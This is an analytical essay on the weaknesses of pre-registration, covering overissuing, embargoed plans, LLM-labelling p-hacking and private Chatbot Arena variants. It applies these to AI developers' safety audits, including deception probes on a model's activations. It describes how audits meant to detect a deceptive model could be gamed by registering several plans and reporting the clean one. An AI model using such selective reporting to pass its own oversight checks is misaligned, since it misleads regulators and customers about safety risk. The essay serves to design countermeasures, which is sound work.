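In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to guarantee that researchers who use language models to label data register their plans before seeing the results. Ordinary pre-registration gives little protection here, because anyone can run a released model as often as they like before registering. Under the proposed protocol, researchers choose their method using current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

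Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews were written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before AI tools that could have written them were widely available, so presumably none were AI-written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. The researchers counted a setup as "hacked" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

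The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They filed their plan on 25 March 2026, then tested six models released later. Across all 20 models, 17 of the 23 hacks in the review task (74%) failed on the next model that gave valid answers, as did 32 of 44 in the diary task (73%). Seven configurations had hacked the last model before the filing. In the registered test, six of those seven failed on Grok 4.20, which xAI released six days after the filing.

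The diary result is less impressive than it sounds because many of the hacks were probably luck, which wouldn't be expected to carry over. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. About a quarter of all valid combinations of model and configuration counted as hacked, so a hack was roughly as likely to work on the next model as a configuration picked at random.

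In the review task, some hacks seem to have exploited a lasting weakness. 26% of hacks carried over, compared with the roughly 12% of all valid combinations that counted as hacked. For example, asking for verdicts on ten reviews at once produced false accusations above the threshold in three successive models from two companies.

The protocol still offers more protection than just waiting for a newer model. Four of the six later models could be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited without committing to a plan could have searched again for one that worked. The wait is also short, with a median of about ten days between a randomly chosen filing date and the next release.

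### Why this is weaker for a developer's own audit

An outside researcher cannot use the next model until its developer releases it, but the developer has checkpoints long before then. A plan the developer files the day before release could therefore be based on months of testing. The developer also decides how to train the model, when to release it and which version to release, so it has some control over which model the plan will apply to.

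A company's next model may also resemble its last one. When Thomas and colleagues looked at each company's models separately, the protocol blocked at least 50% of hacks, but some groups were very small. A probe that misses deception because of how a company trains its models could keep missing it in later generations.

There is also the practical problem that a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to audit that model and can't wait for the next one.

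The nearest equivalent would be for the developer to register its audit before training begins, when the model has no checkpoints to test. Belfield suggests that companies could share other information at that stage, including the model's expected abilities, who will evaluate it, and how many weeks the evaluators will have. A developer could include its analysis plan with this information. It would still have to declare what it had learned from its previous models, and any change to the plan during training would need a dated amendment listing the checkpoints tested by then.

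## Several plans registered and one reported

A plan can be precise, predate the results and match the published report exactly, and still mislead readers who don't know the researchers registered nine others.

### Ways to keep plans in reserve

Yamada defines overissuing as registering many experiments with nearly identical conditions and reporting only the successful ones. Reviewers see one paper linked to one plan, so they can't tell that anything is missing unless they know what else the researcher has registered. In 2018, Yamada noted that nobody had yet explicitly classed overissuing as a questionable practice.

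A researcher can also register one plan and repeat the experiment until it gives the result they want, which Yamada calls "infinite re-experimenting". The final report matches the plan, because plans rarely say the researcher will run the study only once. Yamada thinks this can't be prevented completely unless a third party manages all the data researchers collect after registering.

Registering rival plans takes less work because it requires only one experiment. A researcher could privately register five plans, each naming a different main outcome, then collect the data and reveal only the plan whose outcome was significant. The false-alarm rate is 23%, the same as for someone who picks one of five independent outcomes after seeing all the data. Unlike in PARKing, the revealed plan really was registered before the data were collected.

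Researchers may also file several versions of one plan without marking any as final, which can easily happen by accident. Once the results are in, they can point to whichever version fits best. Claesen and colleagues set aside four plans in their study of *Psychological Science* because each had several versions and none was marked as final.

### Why repetition is cheaper for an AI developer

In *The file-drawer problem is unfixable, and that's OK*, Simonsohn (2016) argued that hiding whole failed studies is not a serious problem because researchers would have to run too many of them. When there is no real effect, only one study in 20 reaches p < 0.05, so a paper with four successful studies would need about 76 failed ones. Researchers can get the same result much more easily by p-hacking a single study.

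This is a good argument about psychology, where each attempt needs new participants, but it is much weaker for safety audits. With the illustrative pass rates used earlier, a faulty model passes 20% of audits, so a developer would need five independent attempts on average to get a pass. Attempts can also be very cheap. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, ran 504 sessions with AI agents for about $61.

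Testing rival plans for a probe takes even less computing power. A developer that saves the model's activations from a single run can try a probe on every layer without running the model again. Yamada expected well-funded laboratories to find these tricks easiest, and the leading AI developers have far more computing power than the tricks require.

### What the registries allow

In 2014, researchers could keep a registration on the Open Science Framework (OSF) private indefinitely, or make a public one private again. Watt and Kennedy (2015), in *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry*, warned that researchers could therefore look at their results before deciding whether to reveal that a plan existed. Their own registry, for parapsychology experiments, made every plan irreversibly public before data collection, as clinical trial registries do.

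In June 2015, OSF began requiring every new registration to become public, either immediately or after an embargo, according to the Center for Open Science's *Important Update to Registrations on OSF*. Older private registrations could stay private. OSF's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s* gives four years as the longest embargo. Until the embargo ends, outsiders who try to open the plan see "page not found", according to *Addressing Fear of Scooping on OSF Preregistrations*. A researcher with five embargoed plans can lift the embargo on one, and readers won't know about the other four for up to four years.

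Researchers can't edit or delete an OSF registration, but they can withdraw it. OSF's *Withdraw a Registration* explains that withdrawal removes the plan and its files but leaves the title, the contributors' names and the researchers' reason, if they gave one. Readers can therefore count withdrawn plans, but may not be able to tell what the researchers had intended to test. Moderators of some specialised registries on OSF can refuse a withdrawal.

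OSF is cutting back for lack of money. It stopped accepting new projects on 16 November 2026, and existing ones become read-only after 19 February 2027. The Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing* says pre-registration will continue as before.

AsPredicted, the other registry that many psychologists use, gives researchers more privacy. Simonsohn, who helped create it, wrote that researchers who never publish a study can keep its plan "private forever", because the site is meant to prevent p-hacking, not to reveal unpublished studies. The site also has no searchable directory of plans, according to *AsPredicted*, a guide from the library ZBW, so readers can find only the plans whose links they have. Simonsohn says a plan takes five minutes to write, so registering ten would take less than an hour.

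### Plans that never lead to a paper

Many registered studies go unshared without any sign of cheating. Ensinck and Lakens, in *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, followed up 169 studies registered on OSF by November 2017. At least four years later, the original researchers had publicly shared 104 of them (61.5%). Ensinck and Lakens estimate that 5,316 of the 9,172 registered studies on OSF, or 58%, have been publicly shared.

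When Ensinck and Lakens asked researchers why a study remained unpublished, the most common reasons were practical, such as lack of time or a change of job. Null results came next, then rejection by journals. Embargoes are often innocent too, since many researchers worry that a rival will steal their idea if they publish the plan early.

There is little direct evidence that researchers deliberately register several plans and report only one. Yamada describes how someone could do it but gives no cases or counts, and Watt and Kennedy describe a loophole without showing that anyone used it. Overissuing would leave groups of near-identical plans from the same team with only one published result, but no one seems to have published a count of such groups. Researchers who abandon a disappointing study in good faith also leave a gap in the record, and readers end up with the same skewed selection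 of results.

### What a developer could do

By analogy, the developer in the example audit could file separate plans for five layers, three sets of prompts or several checkpoints, keep them all under embargo, and cite only the one whose test found no problem. It could also register the plans in different places, with one on OSF, another on AsPredicted and a third published only as a hash. Someone who searched OSF would not find the other two. Even if the developer published ten hashes, readers couldn't tell whether they belonged to ten deception audits or to ten unrelated documents.

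A developer can also get repeated chances from a single public plan by retraining the model after each failure and running the plan again. Suppose it allows up to five rounds, with the usual 10% starting risk and pass rates. If retraining never removes a fault but each round gives an independent verdict, a clean result lowers the risk only to 7%, the same as with five plans. If each retraining has a 50% chance of removing a fault and never adds one, the risk falls to 3.3%. A reader who sees only the final report can't tell which case applies, or whether the model failed in earlier rounds.

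No developer appears to have been caught registering several safety audits and reporting only the most favorable one, which isn't surprising when so few register any. The closest documented case involves a public leaderboard.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Companies advertise high rankings, and the site's operators let them test unreleased models there under false names.

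Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the whole period. Meta had 43 when a separate leaderboard for images was included, and academic laboratories had none. According to the conference version of the paper, Meta made one model public, which ranked second.

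Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because the winner probably had some luck with its votes. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

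They also simulated how much a company could gain, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed, and that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They calculated that a company that ran 50 tests would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new users voted on the released model. They also said that their rules on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for.

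LMArena is right about the simulation, but the overlapping margins don't resolve the main criticism. Identical models should have overlapping margins, and a company that can choose between their scores will still publish the higher one. If the identical copies' margins of roughly ±21 points are ordinary 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's figure is smaller because it assumes more votes, which make each score more precise. Singh and many of the other authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

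### How far the leaderboard resembles an audit

In both cases, a company can run many tests, see the results privately and publish the best, while readers assume it ran only one. But Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not whether a model is dangerous, and companies don't register analysis plans for it.

Meta's variants were also presumably different models, so part of any gain from choosing among them may have been real. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. Choosing among five audits of one finished model, however, doesn't make the model safer.

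Another difference is that an outside organisation runs Chatbot Arena in public, which let Singh and colleagues count the variants. If a developer audits its own model, the failed attempts may leave no trace outside the company.

Chatbot Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which gradually corrects a lucky score. A developer could similarly repeat its chosen audit on new prompts and report that result. This would remove luck that came from the original prompts, but it wouldn't help if the developer had chosen a layer where the probe can't detect the fault.

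The site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several unreleased variants and receive the scores privately. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a company to withdraw an unreleased variant before the test is complete. If a company releases a model it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Nobody can stop the test of a model that is already public, and Arena always publishes the score. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants tested privately.

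### One public list of plans

The simplest countermeasure would be for an outside body to keep a public list of every audit plan for a model, numbering each plan when the developer files it. A developer citing a clean result would have to give the plan's place on the list, such as "plan 3 of 5". In the example audit, a reader who saw this would know that the remaining risk could be as high as 7%, instead of 2.4%.

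The list also needs to include the results. Simonsohn cites a finding that about 90% of studies on ClinicalTrials.gov had no results uploaded a year after completion. He also doubts that readers will search a registry and work out which studies are relevant to the one they are reading. That is a serious problem in psychology, where the relevant studies may come from dozens of teams. It is probably a smaller problem for one AI model, because the list might fit on a page.

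Singh and colleagues recommend something similar for Chatbot Arena. They want the operators to publish every score permanently and limit how many private variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

A list of registered plans would omit any test the developer ran without registering. It would also count a vague plan as one entry, even if the plan let the developer choose among five layers.

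### A rule for the final version

A registry could count only the last version of a plan filed before the first audit prompt, while keeping earlier versions visible. If the developer files versions naming layers 30, 40 and 50, in that order, only the analysis of layer 50 can produce a clean result.

The same rule should cover the model. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed the public could use the version on the leaderboard. Arena now requires companies that give its users early access to a model to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model, and it removes the model if they don't. The developer in the example could publish a hash of the audited model's weights, so anyone with access to the released weights could check that they match.

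This rule settles which version counts, but the developer may already have tried all three layers before choosing the last one. The developer could also avoid the rule by filing three separate plans instead of three versions of one.

### Automatic disclosure

A plan embargoed on OSF eventually becomes public unless the researchers withdraw it. Ensinck and Lakens found that this policy substantially increases the number of studies that other scientists learn about. But the embargo can last four years, which is far too long for an AI audit because the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

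A better rule would require the developer to publish all the plans and results for a model on the day of its release. It would also need a fixed deadline, such as 90 days after filing, to cover models that the developer uses only internally. The developer could publish only a hash of the prompts, so that nobody could train a model on them.

In the example, the four unfavourable plans would then appear alongside the clean one. Automatic disclosure would miss plans filed with a registry without this rule. It would also reveal little about a plan the developer had withdrawn, unless the registry kept its contents.

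### Charging for every audit started

The Discovery Certification Protocol, which Ning and colleagues published in September 2026, limits what a developer can gain from repeated attempts. The protocol tests claims that an AI research agent used experiments to find something a similar agent could not have produced without them. Its rule for repeated testing would also work for a safety audit.

An auditor decides in advance the total chance of a wrong verdict it will accept, called the error budget, and divides this budget among the planned audits. An audit uses up its share once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. The protocol also requires a record of every attempt, including those that time out or fail for technical reasons.

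The simplest form of the example audit passes a model only if the probe flags no prompts. Suppose all the audits together may have at most a 5% chance of passing a model for which the probe would flag at least 1% of prompts. The more audits the developer wants to be able to run, the more prompts each one needs.

| Audits allowed | Share of the budget for each | Prompts each audit needs, with none flagged |
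|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 597 |

The prompts within each audit have to be independent, but the audits can overlap, because the chance of passing at least one cannot exceed the sum of the chances of passing each one. Allowing five audits instead of one raises the number of prompts in each by only about half, and a model that the probe flags only once in 10,000 prompts would still pass an audit of 459 prompts more than 95% of the time.

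The protocol counts abandoned audits toward a developer's limit of five. Otherwise, a developer that saw three flags in the first 100 prompts could stop, blame a technical fault and start again as if the audit had never happened. After the fifth audit, the developer can no longer claim a clean result.

Some interruptions really are technical faults, so this will sometimes be unfair. Ning and colleagues accepted a similar drawback in one of their own audits. When a change to protected data spoiled part of a control test, they reported that part of the audit as inconclusive.

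The budget covers only confirmatory audits, which count towards the official verdict. A developer could test five layers informally and then start one official audit on the best. It could also leave some attempts unrecorded. Ning and colleagues expect claimants to be strategic, and want an independent authority to approve each audit and secure the records before it begins. They ran the audits in their paper themselves, without such an authority, and issued no formal certificates.

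An error budget also controls only errors due to chance, so a model whose deception the probe can't detect at any layer may pass all five audits.

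## Whether imperfect pre-registration still reduces bias

Pre-registration could still reduce bias despite these loopholes if it stops enough researchers from picking the analysis that gives the result they want. The best evidence comes from comparisons of registered and unregistered research in medicine, psychology and economics. Researchers were not randomly assigned to register in any of these comparisons, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

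### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results.

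A registered trial has to name its main outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to make that measure the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the trials could have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made success more likely. Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so a change in which trials were published is an unlikely cause. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated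 most of the earlier ones. The institute may have picked questions with more uncertain answers.

On a rough sorting of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, successes among those that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events fell from 7 of 14 earlier trials to 1 of 21 later ones. Earlier trials also more often measured an intermediate sign of disease, such as blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to improve than survival, but this difference explains little of the overall fall.

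The dates are a bigger problem. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the registry opened. Only one of those 18 found a benefit, as did one of the other seven. Registration may have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have changed how they designed the 18 older trials.

The sample is also small. With two successes in 25 trials, the true rate for such trials could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment. Registration probably explains some of the fall in the heart trials, but nobody can say how much, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim it was the cause.

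### 193 pairs of psychology studies

Comparing studies from the same year avoids confounding from whatever else changed around 2000. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or prize for pre-registration with unregistered studies. The two studies in each pair came out in the same year and cited many of the same works. The researchers expected the registered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors.

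| | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Reported p-values wrong enough to change the conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. A power analysis calculates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Registered studies were therefore better planned in this respect, but there was no clear sign that they involved less p-hacking or HARKing.

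The finding on positive results is weaker than it looks. Given the margin of error, the true share of positive results in registered studies could be anywhere from about 55% to 79%. Van den Akker's team also had to count results differently in the two groups. For registered studies, they counted the first result for each registered hypothesis. Unregistered studies had no such list, so the team counted every result except checks and exploratory tests, including minor results that the researchers may never have predicted. This probably lowered the share for unregistered studies and hid part of any difference between the groups.

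Dropped hypotheses could also have hidden some of it. The 193 studies come from the same pool of 459, half of which omitted at least one registered hypothesis, and a hypothesis omitted from the article couldn't count as a negative result.

Three earlier comparisons found fewer positive results in registered work. In one, the rate was 44% for registered work and 96% for other work. But all three included registered reports, which journals can't reject for negative results, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary pre-registration.

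### A registration number or a full plan

Economists can register a trial without attaching an analysis plan, so Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) were able to study the two separately in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. For 83 of the articles, the researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of these had a full plan while 39 did not.

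The team looked at results close to the 5% significance threshold. Without bias, roughly as many should fall just short of it as just past it. An excess on the significant side suggests that researchers pushed results past the threshold, or that journals rejected the ones that fell short. The excess was about as large in registered trials as in unregistered ones, with a difference of two percentage points, well within the range of chance.

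Among registered trials, a full plan did seem to matter. Of the results near the significance threshold, the share that were significant was about ten percentage points lower in trials with a plan than in trials without one. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how many times more likely significant results were to be published than non-significant ones.

| Trials | Advantage of a significant result |
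|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 times |
| Registered, with or without a plan | 1.65 times |
| Registered without a plan | 2.09 times |
| Registered with a full plan | 1.38 times |

On the near-threshold test, trials with a plan did better than trials with bare registration, but not significantly better than unregistered trials. This doesn't establish that full plans work and bare registration doesn't, because the trials with bare registration may have been an unusually bad group. Some researchers may register the minimum because they want the credential, or the result for the 39 articles may be due to chance. There was also no difference between trials with and without a plan at the looser 10% threshold.

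These tests can't detect all p-hacking. They would miss a researcher who switched outcomes and got p = 0.001, because that result is far below the significance threshold. Randomised trials in top economics journals also show little p-hacking to begin with, so registration had little of it to remove.

Brodeur and colleagues wrote their own analysis plan after collecting the test statistics. They report that they had not yet analysed the statistics but can't prove it, so they ask readers to treat the whole study as exploratory. They had not planned to compare trials that had a full plan with trials that didn't.

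### Who chooses to register

In psychology and economics, researchers mostly choose whether to register, and this could distort comparisons between registered and unregistered studies in either direction. Careful researchers may be more likely to register, which would make registered studies look better even if registration did nothing. Researchers may also register when they are already confident of the result. Their studies would then have more positive results for a legitimate reason, and this could hide a real reduction in p-hacking.

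Statistical adjustment only partly helps. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the journal, the authors' universities and similar factors, but they had no measure of how honest the researchers were or what they expected to find. The heart trials don't have this problem because researchers registered every later trial, but that left Kaplan and Irvin with no unregistered trials from the same years, so they couldn't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes.

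An AI developer would have even more freedom to choose which audits to register. It usually has a good idea of how its model behaves, so it could register the audits it expects to pass and run the doubtful ones informally. Registered audits would then pass more often than unregistered ones, even if registration had no effect on how the developer ran them.

### The argument over whether it is worthwhile

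Defenders of pre-registration mostly rely on arguments other than the share of positive results. Lakens argues that registration lets other people judge how hard researchers tried to prove themselves wrong. That argument still holds when researchers break their plans. Claesen and colleagues could count undisclosed deviations only because they had plans to compare with the articles.

Brian Nosek, a co-founder of the Center for Open Science, and colleagues argue in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (2019) that planning an analysis is a skill that takes practice. On this view, clumsy plans are a reason to train researchers rather than abandon pre-registration. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, in *Pre-registration: Why and How* (2021), present pre-registration as a remedy for false positives caused by p-hacking. They accept that fraud and hidden flaws in an experiment's design need other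 remedies.

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, object that preregistration doesn't address psychology's main problem. A statistical test is informative about a theory only if the theory makes a definite prediction and the test checks that prediction. If a theory is so vague that it fits almost any result, a p-value obtained without p-hacking is hardly more useful than a hacked one. They also doubt that writing a plan makes researchers think harder about their theories.

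The registered studies in the 193 pairs had more power analyses and larger samples. Defenders of pre-registration could take this as evidence that the researchers had thought harder about some part of their work, but registration forms often ask for a power analysis, and these researchers may have been more careful to begin with. Neither improvement concerns theory, so Szollosi's main objection stands. That objection supports improving theories as well, but it gives researchers no reason to leave their analyses open.

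In *Preregistration Is Neither Sufficient nor Necessary for Good Science*, Pham and Oh (2021) argue that a registered study can be worthless, that good research can proceed without registration, and that a system built around registration could do harm. Simmons and colleagues agreed with the title but replied that random assignment is neither sufficient nor necessary either, and nobody wants to abandon it. This answers the objection in the title, but it doesn't show how much pre-registration helps, and the evidence for random assignment is much better.

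Rubin (2020) argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that pre-registration is redundant if researchers explain why they chose their hypotheses and analyses, publish their data, materials and code, and show that the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. If a result holds up under 30 different analyses, readers don't need to know which one the researchers had planned.

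Rubin's approach works when readers have all the data. A researcher who runs five experiments and publishes everything about the successful one would satisfy Rubin's conditions without disclosing the other four. A single registered plan wouldn't reveal them either, but a public list of plans might. Rubin's approach is also hard to apply to an AI developer's internal audit, because the developer may keep the model's weights, the prompts and the raw results private. A plan is therefore more useful to a regulator that can't rerun the analysis than to a psychologist who can download the data.

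### Whether readers trust registered work more

An empty plan can do harm if readers trust a study more because of it. Brodeur and colleagues worry that bare registration in economics is "cheap talk" that misleads readers who don't realise how little it requires. The psychologist Sarahanne Field writes in Bayesian Spectacles' *On the Beauty of Publishing an Ugly Registered Report* that ordinary pre-registration is especially open to cheating, because nobody checks the plans as thoroughly as journals check registered reports.

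Experiments have given mixed answers on whether readers trust a result more when the study was pre-registered. Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, showed psychologists a fictional experiment on caffeine and asked how much they trusted the result, from 1 to 9. Among all 654 who finished, the average was 5.3 when the description mentioned a publicly posted plan and 4.9 when it mentioned no plan. The evidence was too weak to settle whether this difference was real. Of the participants who read about a posted plan, 89% failed a check on what they had read. The questions may have been confusing, but many readers may not have noticed the plan.

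*How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* reports a similar experiment in which pre-registration made no difference to how strongly researchers believed a theory. It did make them slightly less suspicious, with researchers taking possible p-hacking into account 34% of the time when the studies were pre-registered and 38% when they weren't. Those who suspected p-hacking believed the theory less.

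Badges may be more persuasive than a sentence in a description. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) describes experiments with 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public. Awarded badges raised trust among the students and scientists, but the experiment with the public found no support for an effect compared with no badges. The badges were for open-science practices in general, so the effect can't be credited to pre-registration alone.

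The experiment closest to a regulator's position concerns criminal cases. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave people fictional cases and summaries of memory research that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. About 90 people with doctorates and 90 without rated how reliable the research was and how likely the suspect was to be guilty. Both groups considered a study with about 1,000 participants more reliable than one with about ten, but pre-registration made no difference to either group.

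None of this affected their judgements of guilt. Even people who recognised that one study was much better than another did not give it more weight. These were short online tasks with nothing at stake, and a regulator would have more time, training and responsibility. But the experiment suggests that people can recognise that evidence is weak and still not act on it.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that registered work gets more credit. In the 193 pairs, registered articles appeared in higher-impact journals, had more citations, and scored almost four times as high on a measure of attention from news and social media. Their larger samples could explain part of this, as could better-known authors.

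### Regulators and customers as readers

Nobody appears to have tested how regulators or customers respond to a registered AI audit. They may barely notice the registration, like the participants in most of these experiments, or they may respond as scientists do to badges, in which case an empty plan could mislead them.

Registration can reduce bias and still leave a customer worse off, as a calculation with the pass rates used earlier shows. Suppose 10% of models are faulty and, without registration, every developer privately picks the best of five independent audits. A model with a clean result then has a 7% chance of being faulty. If all developers register, but only a quarter of the plans bind them to a single audit and the rest still allow five, the average chance falls to 5.9%, so even this poor system helps a little.

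But a customer who takes every registered audit at face value will believe the risk is 2.4%, and will now buy the model if they accept a risk of up to 5%. Before registration, a customer who knew how developers behaved would have put the risk at 7% and asked for more evidence.

In psychology, other laboratories can eventually correct misplaced trust in a study by repeating it, but outsiders can seldom repeat an AI developer's audit. They can test a released model's answers, but they can't run the probe in the example audit without access to the model's activations. By the time someone gets that access, the developer may have replaced the model. A customer misled by an empty plan might not find out until the model does something harmful.

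The studies of registration also can't show directly whether it would make audits more honest. They mostly treat an excess of positive results as the sign of bias, but a developer wants its audit to find no problems. Equivalent evidence for audits would show that registered ones report more problems than unregistered ones of similar models, but too few developers register their audits for anyone to make that comparison.

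Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer are a closer parallel to AI audits, because the company wants a particular answer about its own product. Brodeur and colleagues cite Oostrom (2022), who found that registration requirements reduced the bias in favour of the sponsor's drug. This is encouraging, but they also cite Fang and Humphreys (2015), who found no change in the pattern of p-values near the significance threshold after medical journals began requiring registration.

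In both cases, registration was required. Making it compulsory for AI developers would stop them from registering only the audits they expect to pass. But Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link they found between full plans and less biased results might not hold if everyone had to file a plan. The economists in their sample who wrote full plans mostly did so by choice, whereas a developer that is required to file one may write the least detailed plan the regulator will accept.

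## Which checks catch a broken or empty plan

How little detail a regulator or journal will accept in a plan depends on whether anyone there reads it. Reviewers, editors, the registry and readers could all compare a study's plan with its report, but each can assume that someone else has done it. The PLOS articles showed that reviewers seldom mention the plan.

### Fifty-eight letters to five journals

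In *COMPare*, an Oxford team (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when outsiders do the comparison and tell the journal. They checked all 67 clinical trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that allows researchers to change a trial's outcomes after it starts, provided the article declares and explains the change.

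For each trial, a researcher listed the outcomes in the original plan and looked for each one in the article. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague then repeated it. If the article declared a switch, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. In 13 trials (19%), at least one planned primary outcome was missing altogether. The researchers also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial.

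The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials with an undeclared discrepancy.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print a letter. Across all five journals, the letters led to one formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in the *BMJ*. *Annals* also corrected a data-sharing statement, because the researchers had refused to give the team a protocol (the full trial plan) that the article said was available.

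Although 87% of trials needed a letter, the standard was strict, because one missing secondary outcome was enough. The typical trial had about a dozen secondary outcomes, and leaving one out may not mislead anybody. The 13 trials with a missing primary outcome are more worrying. The *New England Journal* correctly reported 27 of its 28 primary outcomes, the best record of the five journals, although it rejected every letter.

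### Why editors left it to someone else

*JAMA* told Goldacre and colleagues that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol. For the rest, the team had to rely on the shorter registry entry.

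*The Lancet* left the researchers to reply themselves, and its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes were correctly reported. Goldacre's team judged that most of the researchers' replies misunderstood what correct reporting involves. The team sent several responses, and the journal published two.

*Annals* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. Both points are true, and in one trial the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period. But CONSORT already lets researchers replace a bad outcome if they declare the change, and articles in *Annals* declared only 6% of the outcomes they had added. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* both said they lacked the space to report everything, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned outcomes they published.

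The comparison also takes some expertise. The *New England Journal* told journalists that Goldacre's team had wrongly marked an outcome as missing in a hepatitis C drug trial. The plan called for a blood test four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors had pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment. Goldacre's team also made mistakes, though it knew of only two among 756 discrepancies.

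The time required doesn't explain much of journals' reluctance to check. At four hours per trial, the average journal in the study would have needed about nine hours a week. But a journal that checks its articles will find errors and then have to argue with its authors or publish corrections, and it loses nothing obvious by not checking. An AI developer is in much the same position with its own audits, except that outsiders usually can't see the plan or the report.

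### A reviewer with one job

Journals could avoid most of these arguments by comparing the documents before publication. In *Discrepancy review*, Thibault, Hardwicke and colleagues tested adding a reviewer who looks only for undisclosed differences between the registration and the manuscript. They reviewed 21 manuscripts at two journals, and authors acted on most of the comments. This feasibility study had no comparison group, so it shows that journals can run such a check but not how many discrepancies it prevents.

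The main advantage of checking for discrepancies during peer review is probably the timing. Researchers who want to publish have a reason to fix a discrepancy when a reviewer points it out, but after publication the same comment is an accusation. By analogy, a regulator or outside evaluator would have more influence over an audit report before the model's release than after it.

### Registered reports

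A journal that accepts the plan for a registered report commits to publishing the study whatever the results. When the researchers submit the finished article, reviewers compare it with the plan they approved.

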